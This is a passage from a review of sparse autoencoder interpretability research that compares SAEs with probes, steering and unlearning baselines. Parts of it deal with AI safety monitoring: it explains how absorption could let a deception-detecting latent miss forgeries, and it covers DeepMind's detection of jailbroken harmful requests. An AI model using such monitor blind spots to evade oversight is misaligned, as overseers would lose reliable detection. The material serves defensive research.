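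The models had between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, the team replaced each weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A second version was randomized the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. A third was the model before training. As a control, the team gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

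A language model described 100 randomly chosen latents from each SAE, and the team tested whether the descriptions predicted where the latents were active. For Pythia-6.9B, the accuracy curves of the trained and random versions overlap, and only the control is close to chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew.

An SAE trained on a random network can still find latents that are easy to describe, because a latent can track a single word. One such latent is active on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. Text is already sparse, since any given word is absent from most passages, and multiplying word vectors by random matrices largely preserves that structure for the SAE to find.

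Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separates trained networks from random ones. They calculated the entropy of the tokens on which each latent is active, which is zero bits for a latent that responds to a single token and three bits for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose in the later layers of trained models and generally stayed lower in random ones. Only the trained models had latents that responded to many different tokens and still matched their descriptions.

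This largely reconciles the study with the earlier one by Bricken and colleagues, who found that almost the only interpretable latents in a shuffled one-layer model were those for single tokens. An average score hides that difference because a latent for "Stark" counts as much as one for an abstract idea.

A commenter on *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the random-transformer result, summarised replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and other interpretability researchers, who accepted the result but thought the automated scoring method partly explained it. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) makes the related point that a score based on a description mixes up how interpretable the latent is with how good the description is. The choice of data matters too. Heap's team cites a study by Karvonen and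 colleagues in which SAEs found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones.

The largest model in the Heap study is probably far smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet. The trend with size suggests that automated scores would be even less informative for a frontier model. The entropy test might work better on a frontier model if larger models have more abstract latents, but that is a guess.

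### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE. They made three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions are random and never change.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting point must stay at 0.8 or more.
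- With a frozen encoder, the weights that determine what a latent responds to are random. Training can adjust only its threshold and its decoder direction.

The table gives scores for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, about 160 active per token, at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Each score is an average over three training runs. In the probing tests, a classifier tries to recognise a concept from one or five latents, and guessing would score 0.50. In the editing test, researchers try to change one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

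| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing, one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Probing, five latents | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that current tests can't confirm that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

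It is too strong to say that the baselines "match" the fully trained SAE. The paper's main comparison uses the best baseline for each measure, so the probing score comes from the frozen decoder and the editing score from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline does well on every measure. Across two models, three layers and two SAE designs, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing with one latent and 20 of 30 for editing.

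The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. If a latent starts at direction $\mathbf{r}$ and a useful feature lies along a perpendicular direction $\mathbf{y}$, the latent can move to

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{y}$$

and still satisfy the limit. Its similarity to the feature is then 0.6. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so the latent can learn a great deal without breaking the rule. The encoder is free to learn as well. A stricter limit of 0.95 reduced explained variance to 0.69 but only lowered the probing score to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68, which is better evidence that these two tests are lenient.

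A very large dictionary also makes probing easier, because with more than 70,000 latents to choose from, a few will track almost any concept by chance.

The group's test on synthetic data is harder to dismiss. The data was built from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK found 43 percent of the true directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka (a design explained below) found only 7 to 9 percent, mostly the common ones. The Conjecture team had recovered nearly all its features in 2022, but with only twice as many features as dimensions, not 32 times as many. The new test may be too hard in one respect, because 20 active features in 100 dimensions are more crowded than 160 in 2,304.

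Some of the apparent ties may come from unreliable tests. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), David Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. An SAE scored worse on one test the longer it trained, and another test could rank SAEs in the wrong order in cases where the true features were known. Chanin recommends dropping both. The other tests were noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than researchers had assumed.

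The largest model Korznikov tested was Llama 3 8B. The best partly frozen SAE fell further behind the trained SAE on explained variance there than in Gemma, but stayed within 4 percent of it on single-latent probing and editing. This gives little reason to think the same tests would better distinguish trained SAEs from partly frozen ones on a frontier model. Anthropic compared Claude's latents with neurons, which are an easier baseline to beat than a partly frozen SAE.

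### The same training with a different seed

An SAE starts from random weights, set by a number called the seed. If latents correspond to features of the model, two SAEs that differ only in their seed should learn mostly the same latents.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained with different random seeds often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that only about 30 percent of latents were shared between seeds in dictionaries with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B. TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty.

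Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, examined the latents that fail to reappear in other runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a latent from one SAE as reappearing in another if the second SAE had a latent whose direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 percent of the runs, but few latents were close to that average, as many reappeared in almost every run and a smaller group in almost none.

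Gerasimov and colleagues classified a latent as stable if it reappeared in at least 95 percent of runs and as unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 percent.

| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens on which the average latent is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions that mention a "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Descriptions that mention a "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

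Unstable latents tend to respond to fragments of words, punctuation or capital letters, and stable ones to phrases and broader meanings. GPT-5 could distinguish the two groups with 88 percent accuracy using only their descriptions. Removing unstable latents also harmed the model's predictions less than removing stable ones, even though the team removed four times as many unstable latents to compensate for their lower activity.

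Together, the unstable latents still occupy much the same region of activation space in every run, even though their individual directions differ, so they are not simply noise. Suppose that region is a plane. One SAE might cover it with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. No direction in the first set has a similarity above 0.5 with any in the second, so none of the latents match by the team's rule. But both sets describe the same plane, and the choice between them is arbitrary.

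The same group made dictionaries more stable by pooling the latents from several runs, removing duplicates, keeping the ones most likely to reappear and briefly training a new SAE from them. The new SAE explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. However, the method requires training several SAEs first, which would take a great deal of compute for a dictionary the size of Claude's.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, propose a cheaper remedy. An ordinary SAE can learn encoder weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ that point in quite a different direction from the same latent's decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$. They force the two to satisfy

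$$\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_i = 1$$

for every latent. In standard SAEs, latents with a value near 1 were more likely to reappear in another run, with a correlation of 0.65. Enforcing the rule made dictionaries more similar across seeds and nearly eliminated dead latents. Brzozowski and Chung tried it only on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, and say that its value for larger models is an open question.

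Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published repeated runs for a frontier model. Anthropic's three Claude dictionaries differ in size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the seed. If the pattern that Paulo and Belrose found in small models holds, the L1 penalty in the Claude SAEs may have made them more stable across seeds than OpenAI's TopK dictionary for GPT-4.

### More data for the same dictionary

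*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) examines how much data an SAE needs before its latents stabilize. It compares SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million.

They matched every latent with a partner in the reference SAE, once by encoder weights and once by decoder direction. In the table, "same partner" means both methods picked the same latent. A "strict match" also requires both similarities to exceed 0.7. The figures are for Gemma 2 2B.

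| SAE design | Training tokens | Same partner | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction quality stabilized much sooner, and even the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens came fairly close to the reference. An SAE can therefore become good at reconstructing activations long before its individual latents are reproducible.

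Sharing a partner is a weak sign of agreement. In one such pair with middling similarity, one latent's description covered medical topics, while the other's covered mathematical expressions and code. In a closely aligned pair, both latents responded to comparative adjectives and adverbs.

Even two SAEs trained on the full 500 million tokens would not match perfectly if their seeds differed, so 100 percent is the wrong target for these figures. The runs also seem to have started from the same random weights. Ghosh and colleagues print three matched pairs as examples, and two of them have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely with independent seeds. Korznikov's team found that many decoder directions stay near their starting point early in training, so a shared start could make two SAEs look alike, and different seeds might produce even fewer strict matches. Brzozowski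 and Chung say a shared start is why another design, the archetypal SAE, had seemed unusually stable.

The paper also proves that SAEs trained on more data eventually learn the same latents, but only if a single best dictionary exists and training finds it. There may be no single best dictionary for the plane that different SAEs cover in different ways.

Frontier runs use more data but also have far more latents to train. OpenAI used 40 billion tokens for 16 million latents, or about 2,500 tokens per latent. For the smaller of the two dictionaries Ghosh's team used, which has 16,384 latents, 50 million tokens is about 3,000 per latent. If this ratio is what matters, many latents in the GPT-4 dictionary could still be far from settled, but nobody has tested that.

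### One concept, several latents

Dictionary size also changes which latents an SAE finds. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in the smallest of Anthropic's three Claude dictionaries, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. This is called feature splitting, and unlike most of the problems in this section, it has been seen directly in a commercial model.

Splitting can be useful, since someone who wants to monitor mentions of a particular bridge needs a narrower latent than one for the whole city. But it also makes it unclear how many San Francisco features Claude has.

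Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that there may be no single correct set of features. They moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some added information that the smaller SAE lacked, while others could replace latents it already had. They also trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first, and it broke many latents into simpler parts. A latent for Einstein, for example, split into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people.

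A larger dictionary therefore doesn't simply add missing concepts to a fixed list. This work used small models, but the Claude example suggests that the problem remains in larger models. Researchers may have to choose a dictionary size that suits their task.

Absorption is a more harmful kind of splitting, because it leaves a gap in a latent that otherwise seems easy to understand. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described it in *A Is for Absorption* (2024), using latents for a word's first letter. A latent might activate on nearly every word that starts with S but not on "short", because a separate latent for "short" also encodes its first letter.

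The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activation for "short" is $\mathbf{s} + \mathbf{t}$, where $\mathbf{s}$ stands for starting with S, $\mathbf{t}$ stands for the word itself, and the two are perpendicular with length 1. An SAE can reconstruct it perfectly in two ways:

| | Active latents | L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One latent for $\mathbf{s}$ and one for $\mathbf{t}$, each at 1 | 2 | $2\lambda$ |
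| One latent along $(\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{t})/\sqrt{2}$, at 1.41 | 1 | $1.41\lambda$ |

The second needs fewer active latents. The S latent has encoder weights $\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{t}$, which produce 1 on other words that start with S but $1 - 1 = 0$ on "short".

A safety monitor could fail in the same way. If a dictionary had a general latent for deception and a separate one for forged documents, the general latent might not activate on forgeries, and the examples that activate it most strongly would not reveal the gap.

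Chanin's group found that changing an SAE's size or sparsity was not enough to eliminate absorption, and Ghosh and colleagues found that more data did not reliably reduce it. Neither group studied a frontier model. But absorption results from the training objective when some concepts contain others, and frontier models surely represent many such concepts, so SAEs trained on them probably have the same problem.

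### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bart Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE (2025), named after Russian nesting dolls, to reduce splitting and absorption. It places the latents in a fixed order and requires the first few to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest, then the first few hundred or thousand, and so on up to the full dictionary:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in M} \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}\|_2^2$$

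Here $\hat{\mathbf{x}}_{1:m}$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and $M$ is the list of group sizes. Ghosh and colleagues used group sizes of 512, 1,536, 3,584, 7,680 and 16,384 for their 16,384-latent dictionaries.

In the "short" example, the general S latent would normally belong to an early group and the latent for "short" to a later one. The early group has to reconstruct "short" on its own, so switching off the S latent now increases the error.

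Bussmann's group reported that Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma 2 2B showed less absorption and did better at probing and at removing chosen concepts, but had slightly worse reconstruction. Korznikov and colleagues found a larger drop in reconstruction quality on synthetic data with related features. With 100 latents active, the Matryoshka SAE explained 84 percent of the variance, compared with 89 percent for BatchTopK and 95 percent for TopK. It also recovered the true features least well, with an average similarity of 0.38 between a true feature and the closest latent, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.83 for TopK.

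These results may not conflict, because a design that protects broad concepts can do well on tests of those concepts and badly on a test that counts every feature equally. TopK's lead on synthetic data may also mean little in practice, since Korznikov's group found no such advantage on real activations.

Google DeepMind used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, on models with up to 27 billion parameters. Frontier developers could use it too, but it would weaken reconstruction, which is already a problem in their models.

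### Features with more than one dimension

Real language models contain feature manifolds, which take up more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week as a circle, and the months as another. Each day is a seventh of a turn from the next, so a model can find the day two days after Monday by moving two steps around the circle. Changing the position on the circle in Mistral and Llama changed their answers, which is evidence that these models use the circle.

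When an SAE divides such a circle among several latents, each latent might have a sensible description, such as "Monday", even though the dictionary doesn't contain the circle that the model calculates with. A circle can also be divided in many equally good ways. Gerasimov's team cites an argument by Bhalla and colleagues that we should therefore expect SAEs to vary between seeds when concepts have several dimensions.

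Anthropic's *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, decides where to break a line of text. The model tracks the number of characters in the line along a curve in activation space, and sparse latents divide that curve into overlapping stretches. So these shapes are not limited to small models, though seeing how the latents fit together required a closer look at the geometry.

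The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct also has structure. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Riggs and Tegmark, 2024) studied this error, mainly with Gemma Scope. A linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error and more than 90 percent of the variation in its size. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly.

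Much of the reconstruction error is predictable, so researchers can't ignore it as random noise. It may contain features that the dictionary lacks or that sparse latents represent badly. OpenAI's scaling law for GPT-4 also includes an error that a larger dictionary doesn't remove, but the company did not report how much of that error has structure.

### Supposed features for reasoning

Researchers have also claimed to find latents for reasoning. They commonly compare each latent's activity on text in which a model reasons step by step with its activity on other text, then select the latents that differ most. But reasoning text uses words such as "wait" and "therefore" more often, so a latent for one of those words could be selected too.

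Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They selected the 100 most promising latents from each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each latent, they took text that contained no reasoning and inserted a few of the words or short phrases that activated the latent most strongly. This activated 45 to 90 percent of the latents, depending on the combination.

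For latents that passed, the team used a language model to look for two kinds of counterexample: text without reasoning that activated the latent, and rewordings of real reasoning that kept the meaning but made the latent inactive. None of the latents tested this way met the team's definition of a reasoning feature.

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason why an SAE might favour such cues. Suppose an activation contains a cue of size 1 along one direction and a reasoning pattern, also of size 1, spread across 100 other directions, so that each of those carries about 0.1. With a sparsity penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$, the best sparse description shrinks every value by 0.2 and sets any value smaller than that to zero. The cue keeps 0.8 of its size, but at most about 5 percent of the reasoning pattern's squared size survives, even though the SAE has all the right directions.

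The method judges a latent by its highest activity anywhere in a passage, which biases it towards latents that respond strongly to one word. The definition is also strict, since a latent for a particular kind of deduction could be useful and still fail when someone rewords the text. The results do not rule out internal reasoning in the models, which could involve many latents together.

A frontier model might represent reasoning more abstractly, and some similar attempts to find a simpler explanation for Anthropic's code-error and addition latents failed. But the argument about sparsity doesn't depend on model size. DeepSeek R1 would be a good model to test because its weights and Goodfire's SAEs for it are public.

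## Whether autoencoders beat simpler methods

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be useful even if it doesn't find a model's true features. If it helps people detect harmful requests or change what a model writes, it matters less that its latents vary from run to run. To judge usefulness, researchers have to compare the SAE with the simplest method that does the same job. Starting in late 2024, several groups made this comparison on open models, and the SAE usually did worse.

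### Classifying text under difficult conditions

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the broadest comparison. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball, and recorded Gemma 2 9B's activation at the last token of each text. As baselines, they trained logistic regression (a linear probe) and four other standard classifiers on the raw activations. For the SAE probe, they ran the activations through a Gemma Scope SAE, kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on them.

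Each classifier's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect classifier scores 1.

Training many probes and reporting the one with the best test score can make almost any new method look helpful. To avoid this, the team asked whether adding SAE probes to the options would help a practitioner who picks a method by its score on separate validation data and only then looks at the test score. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would choose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score would fall slightly.

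The team had expected SAEs to do better when the data was poor, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful latents is less likely to learn chance patterns in the training set.

| Problem with the data | Range tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Few examples | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5 to 95 percent "yes" examples | No average improvement |
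| Wrong labels | Up to half of the labels flipped | No average improvement |
| Unfamiliar test data | 8 tasks with translated or altered text | Often worse than logistic regression |

An SAE probe can fail on unfamiliar text. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French, because it wasn't active on the French phrase. Some latents work across languages, but someone who picks a latent using English examples can't assume it will.

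In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported that SAE classifiers slightly outperformed linear probes at detecting misuse of biology. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check this result because they had no access to the dataset, but they suspected that the baseline was weak. The Anthropic team had trained the SAE classifiers on each latent's highest value in the prompt, and the linear probes on the highest value of each coordinate of the raw activation. Single coordinates have no special meaning, so their highest values are not very informative.

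Kantamneni and colleagues showed on 60 of their datasets how much the choice of baseline matters. SAE probes that used only the last token won on 2.2 percent of datasets. Probes that used every token won on 19.6 percent against a last-token baseline, but on only 8.7 percent when the baseline could also use every token, through a learned weighting. Jack Gallifant and colleagues had reported better results for SAE classifiers on safety-related data, but they compared them only with single-token baselines.

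The team had also published more favourable results a few months earlier. The post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the final results as "substantially more negative."

### Detecting harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the Google DeepMind team behind Gemma Scope reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They tried to detect harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, even when the user had added a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that were not in the training set. The test also included harmless requests that quoted harmful text, such as a request to repeat it in capital letters.

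An ordinary linear probe had an AUC above 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could fit the training data well. Probes with about 20 latents fit it but were distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training of the SAEs on chats closed only about half the gap.

The latents did not capture some of the relevant information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction scored 0.048 lower on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on the original activation, or 0.039 lower when the SAE had been trained further on chats. Another possible explanation is that "harmful intent" depends on many concepts and on the labellers' judgement, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it. Smith and colleagues guess that several causes contributed.

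The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority. They said this result would not have been enough on its own, but other groups had found similar problems when using SAEs for probing, steering and unlearning, and most of the successes seemed narrow. In one, Adam Karvonen and others used SAEs to stop a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for text patterns, and did better than with other methods. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should be easier to find tasks where they win. The team kept SAEs as one of their tools and released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

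### Steering and detecting concepts

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods for making a model write about a chosen concept and for detecting that concept in text. They tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that supposedly represented it. For the methods that needed training, a language model wrote 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept.

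A language model judged the steered text from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give a score of 1.2, and a single zero makes the score zero, so a method can't score well by forcing in the concept if that ruins the answer. The table shows averages over the four layers. Detection scores are AUCs.

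| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking a model to detect or include the concept) | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small set of added weights) | — | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (learning one direction for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
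| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | — |

The SAE's poor detection score came largely from bad descriptions. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples to choose the latent, the score rose to 0.917. But using labels gives up the SAE's advantage of not needing them, and a classifier that only counted words scored about as well.

Choosing a latent in this way did not improve steering, and a direction that detects a concept well may be a poor one for producing it. The linear probe, for example, was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering.

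Difference in means usually failed in Anthropic's test on Claude, where it had only one or two positive examples per concept. With 72 positive examples, it beat the SAE on both tasks. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the 2B model and 1.07 on the 9B model, while the SAE scored between 0.13 and 0.20 on both. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these scores give no sign that SAE steering catches up as models grow.

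In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that better-chosen latents would steer better. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B with tags that users had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept up to 50 of the best matches per forum. They also filtered out latents with little effect on the output, using a score devised by Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov, and tuned the steering strength for each latent. On several forums the latents scored much better than the original SAE result and about as well as LoRA had in the AxBench tests, but they still did worse than prompting.

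Jørgensen and Hansen's results are not directly comparable with AxBench's. Prompting also improved with the Stack Exchange tags, which suggests that these concepts were easier to write about. And because Jørgensen and Hansen kept the latents that best matched a tag, their result shows how well good latents can steer, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find no good latent for it. Filtering latents by their effect on the output added only a little, so most of the gain came from better matching.

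They describe steering as "controlled damage" and expect it to be more useful for checking what a latent represents than for controlling a product. They also note that prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions.

Another 2026 comparison, CLaS-Bench, tested steering Llama 3.1 8B to answer in a chosen language. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that difference in means scored 84.5 on the raw activations and 42.3 on SAE latents. The two versions were applied at different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

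### Removing dangerous knowledge

Unlearning means removing a model's knowledge of one subject without harming the rest. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to remove biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon from two Gemma models with about 2 billion parameters. They started with 1,273 multiple-choice questions and, to exclude lucky guesses, kept only those the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 questions for the older model.

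Setting a relevant latent to zero had no noticeable effect. Changing the model's answers required setting the latent to a negative value whenever it became active. For example, a latent for evolution and natural selection was active on a question about antibiotic resistance in bats. Setting it to about −20 made the model switch from the correct answer to a wrong one with more than 99 percent confidence, but barely changed its predictions on ordinary text.

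Removing more of the knowledge required intervening on 10 or more latents at once. Farrell and colleagues compared this method with RMU, which fine-tunes the model to scramble its activations on dangerous text. Both methods could remove similar amounts of knowledge from Gemma 2 2B. The SAE method harmed answers on unrelated subjects, such as history and geography, more than RMU did, but it harmed predictions on ordinary web text less.

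In another test, the team used the SAE's encoder to detect dangerous text but edited random directions instead of the SAE's own. This made unlearning much less effective in Gemma 2 2B. In the older model, random directions worked just as well, so the SAE may simply have detected the subject and disrupted whatever the model did next. The knowledge remained in both models' weights, so the method could protect a model that people use through an API but not one they can download.

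Researchers have continued to develop the approach in papers such as *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) and *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026).

### Does better reconstruction help?

Much of the work on SAE design has aimed to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tested whether this leads to better practical results. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and scored them on eight measures, including unlearning and the removal of unwanted cues. One test of cue removal uses a classifier that should recognise a person's profession but has learned to rely on gender. Researchers check whether switching off a few latents corrects it.

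SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on other measures. At the usual levels of sparsity, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed activations worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures. The original ReLU design had the worst reconstruction, but it was the best at recognising a concept from a single latent when more than 200 latents were active per token.

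Larger dictionaries improved reconstruction and made latents easier to describe, but in most designs they also made absorption worse and unwanted cues harder to remove, probably because the SAE had split each concept among more latents. Matryoshka SAEs mostly avoided these problems. Reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to how useful the extra latents will be to a company considering paying for a very large dictionary.

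Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Probes built with newer designs performed slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

The size of the subject model affected the SAEBench results too. Matryoshka's advantage at removing unwanted cues appeared in Gemma 2 2B but not in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues think the smaller model represents professions and demographic groups too weakly for the test to work. Tests on very small models can therefore mislead researchers about which SAE design is best, although a 2-billion-parameter open model was large enough to show the difference.

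Chanin's audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, casts doubt on some of these scores. SAEBench also mainly compares SAEs with one another, and it acknowledges that other methods do better on several of its tasks.

### Finding what nobody thought to label

Defenders of SAEs reply that most of these comparisons test the wrong use, because the point of learning latents without labels is to find concepts nobody was looking for.

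A comparison on labelled data starts after someone has already discovered the concept to look for. It also favours the probe, which can use the whole activation and adjust its direction to fit the exact distinction in the labels. The SAE has to use latents it learned earlier for a different purpose, and it loses some of the information in the activation. If a model represents harm slightly differently from how the labellers define it, a good SAE might capture the model's version and score worse as a result.

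Sam Marks, the first author of *Sparse Feature Circuits*, made a related objection to the DeepMind study in an online discussion. He expected that even an SAE that broke activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not generalise much better than a probe. He thought a fairer test would have a person read the latents' descriptions and decide which ones the classifier may use. A member of the DeepMind team replied that detecting harmful intent matters in practice, so if probes can do it and SAEs can't, that still counts against SAEs.

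Kantamneni's team had tried something close to Marks's test, but had a language model, instead of a person, rank eight latents by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. On two of three tasks with unfamiliar test data, keeping only the most relevant latent raised the AUC, by 0.024 and 0.052. The third task seemed to need all eight. The two gains were much smaller than the drop in performance that unfamiliar data had caused.

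The best evidence that SAEs help with discovery comes from finding faults in datasets. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well without recognising harm. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training their probes. The SAE therefore contributed to the near-perfect linear probe's success on unfamiliar prompts.

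Kantamneni's team made similar discoveries. In a dataset of human and AI writing, a latent for full stops and other punctuation distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. In CoLA, a standard set of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, a latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels and was often right. When three language models judged 1,000 of the sentences, their majority verdict contradicted 25 percent of the labels.

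The team then found that logistic regression could reveal both problems. They ran their probe for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it responded most strongly to punctuation. This procedure doesn't require knowing the answer in advance, but they tried it only after they had used an SAE to identify the problems, so they had an easier task than finding them in the first place.

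The SAE kept some advantages. On the mislabelled CoLA sentences, the single latent was considerably more accurate than logistic regression, perhaps because the SAE had learned it without seeing the faulty labels. A probe gives only one direction, which may mix several cues, while an SAE can separate them. People can also look up descriptions of many latents on Neuronpedia without training anything.

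The same procedure can generate hypotheses about other labelled text. Researchers look for latents that are more active in one group of texts than in another, then treat the descriptions of those latents as guesses about how the groups differ. Smith and colleagues list this and model auditing among the promising uses of SAEs. But another participant in the discussion with Marks doubted whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that don't require access to a model's internals or compute-intensive training beforehand.

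A direct test would be to hide several cues in a dataset, give different tools to groups of people who don't know the cues, and count how many each group finds in a fixed time. The studies of faulty datasets did not do this. Auditing games, in which teams look for a flaw deliberately trained into a model, are closer to such a test.

Marks attributes only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value to finding unexpected problems. He sees more value in correcting a known problem when no data can isolate it. SHIFT, a procedure he developed with colleagues, removed a gender cue from a profession classifier without any examples labelled by gender. Researchers later found that simply deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident that SHIFT would succeed on harder tasks, though he still thought the argument for the approach was sound.

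### Who ran the comparisons

The 2024 papers on Claude and GPT-4 could not have settled whether autoencoders beat simpler methods. Anthropic tried simpler steering only on concepts where its latents had already succeeded. OpenAI used its 61 classification tasks to compare dictionaries with one another, which doesn't show whether an ordinary probe would have done better. Both companies had the models and skills to run stronger baselines, but their papers were mainly about whether SAEs could scale. Researchers later asked whether to use an SAE instead of a probe.

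Studies of this question came from several kinds of institution. Wu's team was mostly at Stanford, and Kantamneni and Engels were at MIT. Farrell's study and SAEBench came out of the MATS programme. But the harmful-intent study came from DeepMind, a frontier company whose researchers had invested heavily in the method they were criticising.

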